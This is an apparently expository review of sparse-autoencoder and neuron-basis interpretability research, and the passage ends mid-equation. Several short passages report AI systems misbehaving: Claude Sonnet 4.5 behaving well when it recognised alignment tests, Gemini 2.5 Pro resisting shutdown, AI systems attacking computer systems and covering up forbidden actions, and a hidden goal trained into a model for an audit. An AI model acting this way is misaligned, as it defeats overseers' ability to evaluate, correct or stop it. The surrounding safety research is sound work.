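Probing may be one task for which SAEs are poorly suited. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with other probes on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which a list of meaningful latents seemed likely to help: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes occasionally won on individual datasets, but no combination of SAE probes and other probes that the researchers devised was consistently better than a combination of the other probes alone.

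Smith and colleagues thought these findings were broadly consistent with their own. In their reading, sparse probes had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, or possibly when data were scarce. The SAE probes also did better on simple datasets where one latent was highly relevant than on subtler ones.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering in *AxBench*. They took concepts from existing labels for Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. For steering, a language model judged whether the steered model's answers expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, the same calculation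 that produces a steering vector. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

Since the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, each should have had a matching latent. A latent with an inaccurate label would score badly even if it tracked some other concept well, so the test measures the SAE and its labels together. The test also relies on another model's ratings, and benchmark scores are not always reliable.

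Most other comparisons had similar results. Smith and colleagues cite negative results on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) and work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. As an exception, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs in a study of biology-related misuse when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. This can help when the evidence is scattered through a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not systematically beat probes that use attention to combine information from different tokens.

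SAEs clearly outperformed good alternatives mainly in settings that Smith and colleagues considered niche or contrived. One involved detecting regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. An SAE probably learns this simple concept easily.

### What a failed probe can show

Marks accepted the probing results but disagreed with DeepMind's team about what the experiments had tested. The team saw the results as evidence about two hopes for SAEs, that latents represent concepts crisply and that together they form a complete decomposition. Marks replied that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. On this account, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a claim about classification that could be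 false however good SAEs are.

An accidental pattern in an early version of DeepMind's training set shows how a perfect dictionary could fail the test. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. If an SAE had a latent that detected questions without error, a probe limited to one latent might choose it because it helps to separate the training examples. The probe would then rely on the wrong concept and misclassify harmful questions, even though the dictionary described the prompts accurately.

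Marks considers it a fairer test to let a person choose which latents a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had tried this in earlier work, using a method called SHIFT on a classifier that predicted professions from biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed the latents that seemed to represent gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it looked and became less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder ones, but still thought almost no other method could tackle this kind of problem.

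SHIFT is hard to classify as either discovery or action. The researchers acted on gender, a known concept, and the SAE was useful because it supplied directions for a concept they had no labelled data to isolate. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases like this, and only about 35% from discovering unanticipated problems. If that's right, the availability of suitable examples may matter more than the distinction between discovery and action, since a probe can't learn even a known concept without them. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could create the data instead.

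A member of DeepMind's team answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. If SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, their failure at a task where linear probes work counts against them. A result slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

Marks's argument defends the claim that latents might be the model's features well, since a failed probe is compatible with that claim. It gives less support to the view that an SAE is a tool, because anyone who judges a dictionary by its usefulness has to accept that a simpler method did better on this task.

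### Discoveries, and the alternatives to them

In the same study, an SAE also exposed the problem with the questions, which is the kind of success the position paper predicts. When the researchers looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. Other accidental differences included prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe as well, so its final score partly reflects work done with an SAE.

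Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs in a similar way on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. So many of the labels were wrong that one latent tracked grammaticality about as accurately as the labels did. But they found that simpler methods could detect poor labels and accidental correlations about as well. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have cleaned their own data without an SAE, given more time.

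The same approach can generate hypotheses about text in general. A researcher with a set of headlines and the number of clicks each received can look for latents that predict clicks, read the headlines that activate them, and write down what those headlines share. Each description is a hypothesis to test on new headlines. A latent can be useful here even if the language model never uses it, because the researcher is studying the headlines, not the model.

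Discoveries about a model require more, because the latent has to lead to something in the model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) list cases where they think SAEs helped. Researchers found that models represent internally whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. They also found signs that a model was planning ahead without stating this in its output. In an auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, SAEs helped researchers find a hidden goal that another group had trained into a model.

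In the auditing exercise, too, searching the model's training data by meaning was a simpler method and a good alternative to using an SAE. Marks concluded from this that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised. These cases show that SAEs can lead people to discoveries, but it is less clear whether they do so better than other methods. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply them without access to its activations and without first training a dictionary.

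### Averaging over a turn

Anthropic uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour in its own models. Its researchers typically start from a transcript that shows such behaviour and look for important latents that are active in it. These latents often represent something more general, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. The researchers can then use them to monitor other transcripts or to trace what contributed to the behaviour.

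Reading the latents for every token is difficult because there are so many. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations, many of which concern grammar or word choice. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. With the same L0, this turn-averaged SAE would produce 100 active latents for the whole reply.

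Averaging over tokens favours information that persists, so it mostly loses details tied to single words, along with the order in which things happened. Over 500 tokens, a direction that contributes 5 at a single token and nothing elsewhere adds only 0.01 to the average, while a direction that contributes 1 at every token adds 1.

Der and colleagues trained a turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using many real conversations. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of the correct 88. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits, arithmetic and number systems. The turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what someone auditing the model would want to know. The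 improvement also held for turns 150 times as long as the average turn in training.

For a broader comparison, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the two sets of latents. When asked to identify a turn from its latents among ten random turns, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often point to a particular word or phrase in the text. It judged the turn-averaged latents to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

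A pluralist would expect this finding, in which one dictionary is better for recognising a passage and another for describing it. The finding is weaker evidence that the same activations have rival decompositions, because one SAE was trained on vectors for individual tokens and the other on averaged vectors.

### The laboratories change course

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues now recommend starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finding a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. They favor this approach mainly because they think it will have more impact. They also say that AI's rapid progress has made more safety problems available for study, and that near-complete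 reverse engineering still seems far out of reach.

SAEs are one of the announcement's main case studies. The team spent much of 2024 on them and thinks it learned little in the first half of that year, because it measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. It lowered the priority of SAE research because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovery and welcomes work on them for tasks such as auditing.

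The position paper's preferred example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had apparently stopped misbehaving in alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector by comparing activations on prompts about being tested with activations on prompts about real use. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did not beat this simpler method. One would expect this result from the paper's distinction, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress.

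Sometimes the simplest method is to read what a model writes, without examining its activations. When DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down during a task, it began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team did not investigate further.

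One objection to the new programme is that current usefulness may be a poor guide to what is worth studying. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and argued that demanding foreseeable benefits steers people away from important science. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and want some of the field to pursue it, but they think too many researchers already do because it appeals to them most. The objection also applies to judging SAEs only by current tasks, since a dictionary that matched the model's own structure might be useful in ways nobody has yet tested.

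A year later, Lindsey announced Anthropic's shift to safety work that could produce results within 18 months, but this shift had more to do with the behaviour of its models. The team had previously aimed to decompose models into interpretable components, which SAEs were meant to make possible. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

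Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is more promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with a natural language autoencoder, which they train to describe an activation in words and rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

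## The view that neurons are the better units

SAEs and natural language autoencoders are extra networks that researchers must train before using them to read a language model. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the MLP layers can be read without an extra network, because people can understand the model's own neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, but MLP neurons produce a large part of what it contains.

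Recent models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a gated type of neuron. It takes two readings of the stream, g and u, and computes its activation as

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is the same vector on every input. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.9, so the activation a is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the same values of u give an activation of only about 0.3 in size, and the neuron is nearly off. The neuron can therefore add or subtract w, and researchers often interpret the two signs, or poles, separately.

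### Rereading the classic examples

The broadest version of the argument is in Cammarata's essay of October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its best-known examples. Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

One of the examples came from an image-recognition network, in which Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in 2019 where a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across neurons with other functions, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

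Another example was the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that many early interpretability studies used, where almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. In a model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

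If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have neurons that are harder to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found their neurons broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is strong evidence about one image classifier, but a classifier may have much less to store than a language model. Some image classifiers also lack readable neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an older network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than ones based on principal components.

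Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect a pattern related to one it already detects, then another related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a reasonable extension of the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that training had combined two unrelated patterns at random.

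This explains how a neuron came to have several triggers, but the neuron still has them. If the sign is the same, it adds the same vector for "iy" as for "do it yourself", so later layers need other information to tell the two apart. The history is also useful only if researchers can reconstruct it, for instance by following the neuron through training.

### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many also have related minor uses. About 7% combine two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable have all changed since then, so comparing the two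 figures doesn't show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

The 90% figure depends on how a researcher treats weak activations. One neuron in the essay fires strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. A researcher who counts only strong activations will find one job, while one who includes weak activations may find several related jobs. The tool can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. The *Titanic* neuron sometimes detected that the next word would be "boat", but the tool used only earlier text and classed these activations as unrelated.

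Cammarata acknowledges this dependence, treats the figure as a rough guide, and considers it more important to ask why several things share a neuron. In smaller samples of strong activations, about 97% of the cases were not arbitrary mixtures. But a rule that discounts weak or related activations would make SAE latents look better too. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired weakly on other landmarks. The 90% figure is therefore evidence against SAEs only if their latents do worse under the same rule.

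### Describing neurons well enough to predict them

Goodfire's more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons in the chosen experts the model needs. On each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 nats per token, this would be like choosing among 7.8 equally likely tokens instead of 7.4. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

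Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's job by its connections instead of by whether the inputs that trigger it look alike. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier components drove the neuron and how later ones used its output. They then group activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. One mixed case is a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

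AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron fires on Colorado, the description "US states" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any state. Passages about Wyoming or Utah would better test the exact wording.

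Two other tests of the descriptions are more demanding. When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that such a replacement could reverse. That figure is for strong activations, where the descriptions work best. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

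The results may still depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, and proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on familiar text may fail on these inputs, where an auditor would most need it.

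### Reading what a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most descriptions of neurons start from the text that makes them fire. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

They interpret each neuron's output vector with the J-lens. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, this relies on nudging the stream at one layer, recording how the final layer changes, and averaging the response over many positions and prompts. Combining this average with the model's final matrix gives the vector's typical effect on the scores of possible next tokens.

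One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", using negative activations that subtract its vector. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its triggers, and an existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than the claim that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron passes this test, although the name refers to two different people and its triggers have little else in common. To predict when the neuron will fire, someone still has to learn both triggers.

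Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is surprising because Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on every layer and found that its latents were usually active at only one layer for a given token. Both results can hold if the model can process a vector in much the same way at many layers while the rest of the stream changes. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact.

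In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens results. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

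Like SAEs, neurons do worse than probes at detection when labelled examples are available. Neurons need neither labels nor a dictionary, so they compete with SAEs most directly when an investigator has no labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had fine-tuned into models.

### Neurons against latents in a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already compared neurons with SAE latents on the same task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units of each kind by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their average values. They then measured how much of the preference remained.

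About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Once the researchers used a better method for estimating effects, neurons matched the SAE latents, and using neurons requires no dictionary training and introduces no reconstruction error.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they measured the MLP block's output after its second matrix, where it is already in the stream's coordinates. Circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons, although both describe the same block. Arora and colleagues think this is because the neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not. The comparison shows that the individual numbers in the stream are much less readable than the neurons.

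In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But the 23 neurons leave most of the circuit unexplained, and Arora and colleagues concede that such circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

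### Larger models need more of them

The 2.9% figure from Goodfire comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

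In all four families of ordinary (dense) models in the study, the share fell and the number rose as model size increased. The increase in the number ranged from 1.4-fold in Granite to 20-fold in Gemma 3. The limit may account for some of this increase, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, which makes an allowance of 2.9% smaller in absolute terms.

These numbers are not directly comparable to the 200 neurons in the grammar circuit. That circuit only had to preserve a preference between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their average values. The 23-model study set the other neurons to zero and required the model's predictions of ordinary text to stay nearly as good as before.

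inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting its neurons too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons compete in a single ranking, the model needs 12% to stay within the limit.

Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This suggests that much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

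None of this tests Cammarata's 90% figure, since a model might need 286,000 neurons that each have one job. But needing that many would limit how useful single-job neurons are, because a readable explanation of a single prediction can't list them all. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

### What the stream inherits

Each MLP block's contribution to the stream is a sum over its neurons:

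m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Anyone who runs the model can record every activation, so this sum needs no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. If the vectors have readable meanings, researchers get a labelled record of everything the MLP blocks wrote. That record excludes the token's starting vector and the attention outputs. Attention may bring in what neurons wrote at other positions, but it transforms it on the way.

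The record is also long. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so its 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer on each token. Gemma Scope 2 describes the whole stream at one of those layers with 10 to 150 latents, though it leaves part of the stream unexplained. A list of contributions also doesn't immediately show their total. If 500 neurons each contribute 0.02 along some direction, a later layer will receive a strength of 10, although no single neuron looks important. A probe or an SAE latent could detect that direction in one step.

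In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects typical transformers to use something like superposition to compress information in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

One reason is that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has about 240,000 neurons but only 2,304 numbers in its stream. Another reason is that overlapping directions in the stream already cause some interference. Linsefors argues that if the neurons also mixed unrelated computations, there would be too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

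Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents. It yielded fewer active subcomponents than neurons in the MLP layers, whereas heavy superposition would suggest more. The count is reliable only if VPD can find rare subcomponents.

At least one toy model that seemed to show neurons computing in superposition has a different explanation. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The network performed better than expected because the training target unintentionally mixed the inputs, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. This removes one piece of evidence that neurons compute in superposition, but it doesn't show that real models avoid it.

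If Linsefors is right, the findings about neurons do not undermine the starting assumption of a residual-stream SAE. They are more relevant to the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained on neurons. On Cammarata's account, the mixed-language neuron closest to their Arabic latent could be a coarse neuron in a very small model, not an arbitrary mixture. The SAE still separated Arabic from the other languages, which that neuron alone did not.

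Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also raise a problem that would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A researcher can estimate how strongly one neuron directly influences a later one by taking the inner product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's reading vector. When the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, many of these products will be well above or below zero by chance. Two neurons that are never active together can therefore appear strongly connected, and knowing what each neuron means will not show whether the model uses the connection.

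## Whether the evidence beats random baselines

An SAE's latents can look meaningful even when the language model has learned nothing, because text has a structure of its own. A model with random weights still gives every occurrence of the token "trainers" the same starting vector, which stays in the residual stream. An SAE trained on this stream may learn a latent that fires only on "trainers". The label "trainers" would accurately describe the text, but not anything the model had learned.

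*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict emotional scenes. The paper reports a similar result from BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. A probe trained on the random model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether the sentences were positive.

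A statistical correction for making many comparisons at once solved the problem in the salmon's case. That isn't enough for a random network, because it can pass along real information about the words it receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network that lacks what researchers hope to find. They can randomise every weight, reset a single block, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained model.

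Researchers can randomise either the language model or the SAE. Training an ordinary SAE on a random language model tests whether the latents depend on what the language model learned. Randomising part or all of an SAE on a trained language model tests whether they depend on what the SAE learned.

### SAEs on models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

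| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores |
| Fully re-randomised | All weights, with each matrix keeping its trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | Each token's starting vector, which is new noise every time the token occurs |

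The control breaks the link between a token and its vector, so the control's latents should look meaningless. For each SAE, a language model labeled 100 randomly chosen latents, then used the labels to predict which tokens in other passages activated each latent.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well. Among the smallest models, random versions had lower label scores than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The researchers trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and the overall results did not change.

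Latents from the trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it tended to stay low, and latents with a wider spread usually had worse labels. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

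One latent at layer 20 of a fully re-randomised model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A latent at layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

In an online discussion of the new results, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had seen the same contrast in their one-layer model in 2023. The commenter added that single-token latents are the easiest kind to label, so an average score can be high even if an SAE has found nothing else. Another participant blamed the evaluation method and expected the latents from random models to be much worse. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly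 Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to put the fault with the metrics.

### Why random weights keep the structure

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs work so well on random models. One is that the input is already a sparse sum of directions, which random weights preserve. If x = Dz, where z is mostly zero and the columns of D are directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

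Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not the sparse code z, so an SAE trained on Wx can find latents that fire on the same inputs as before, as long as W does not discard too much information.

Alternatively, random networks may make their inputs sparser. When the researchers passed artificial data through a small random MLP, SAEs could represent the output efficiently even when the input was Gaussian noise. They did not determine which explanation matters more in transformers. Under either one, an SAE's ability to reconstruct an activation from a few latents is weak evidence that the model learned those latents' directions.

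These results weaken recognisable latents as evidence of what a model has learned, but mainly when the latents are tied to particular tokens. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on text in several scripts and on photographs, and there is no reason to expect a random model to give all of these similar activations. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that rare patterns in language tend to carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

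Researchers have called for measures of how abstract a latent is. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes one that needs neither labels nor a language model as judge. In random pairs of one latent that depends on context and one tied to particular tokens, the context-dependent latent scored higher 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Lin, Sondhi and Qi also examined latents that other researchers had used to defend against jailbreaks. Most of the effective ones responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent.

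Retraining the SAE is another way to distinguish a trained model from a random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high label scores on both a trained and a random GPT-2, but the random model's latents did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different starting point.

### Recovering known directions

Random models can expose a weak metric, but they can't show whether an SAE found the right directions in a trained model. Researchers can test that only on data whose directions they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions,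 while TopK did better.

An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. In 100 dimensions, a random direction captures about 1% of a random vector's squared length. The best of 3,200 typically captures about 12%, and an SAE can then add more directions to cover the rest.

Interference between features makes the test demanding. When 20 features of strength 1 are active along random directions in 100 dimensions, interference typically shifts a reading by about 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in Gemma's residual stream, so the 7% to 9% can't be applied to Gemma. But the data did not make recovery impossible, since TopK did better. The test's features were independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic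 correlations would make the task harder.

They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a larger set of artificial activations with correlated features arranged in hierarchies. They measured the average cosine similarity between the true directions and their closest matches in the SAE. With k = 100, TopK scored 0.83 and explained 95% of the variance, while Matryoshka scored only 0.38 but explained 84%.

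In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, on the same benchmark with its recommended settings. Their average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin matched each latent to a different direction, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the three architectures do not inevitably fail and that the training settings matter.

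### Freezing half of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting point:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder trains normally.
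- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random and never change, while the decoder trains normally.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents most closely associated with a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column comes from RAVEL, a test of whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

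| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels for the fully trained SAE predicted with 90% accuracy whether a latent would fire on a passage, compared with 88% for the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 70%.

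According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These are the scores of the best baseline on each test. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but did poorly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder produced the editing score but did worse at probing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across both models, two architectures and all versions of the baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

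The frozen decoder in the table is also not entirely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. The directions therefore tend to align with those in which the activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell to 0.43.

On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at editing facts, whether or not part of it was frozen. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so these similar scores may mean only that none of the SAEs edited facts well.

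### What the frozen SAEs can still learn

All three baselines learn a good deal. A soft-frozen direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, because 37 degrees has a cosine of 0.8. After turning that far, it has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

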